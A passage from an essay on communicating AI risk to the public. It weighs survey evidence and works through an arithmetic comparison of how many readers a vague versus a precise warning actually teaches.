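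Trippenbach and colleagues kept all 18 messages in the theme test similar in length, so their results cannot show whether longer messages lose people. The simple messages about jobs and children did best, which may seem to support the objection, but the researchers attribute this to those themes being concrete and close to everyday life. A statement about an agent that reschedules the night shift is both more precise and more concrete than one about losing control of AI.

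Some evidence suggests that explanations can still affect people who read them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson described a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These are self-reported changes, which are often unreliable, and they concern worry and policy support rather than understanding.

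Study participants are also an unusually patient audience. In its large surveys, FrameWorks required people to keep each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds and removed anyone who did not finish, whereas someone scrolling on a phone can leave after three words.

A fairer test would let people stop reading whenever they liked, and would count everyone who saw the opening line. Suppose 1,000 people see each version. If 600 read the vague warning and 20% of them can then explain why switching off an agent does not undo its orders, 120 people have understood the point. If only 300 read the precise version but 60% of them can explain it, 180 have. But if a tenth of the readers of each version sign a petition, the vague warning collects 60 signatures and the precise one 30, so a campaign that counted only signatures would choose the vague warning even though fewer people learned from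 it.
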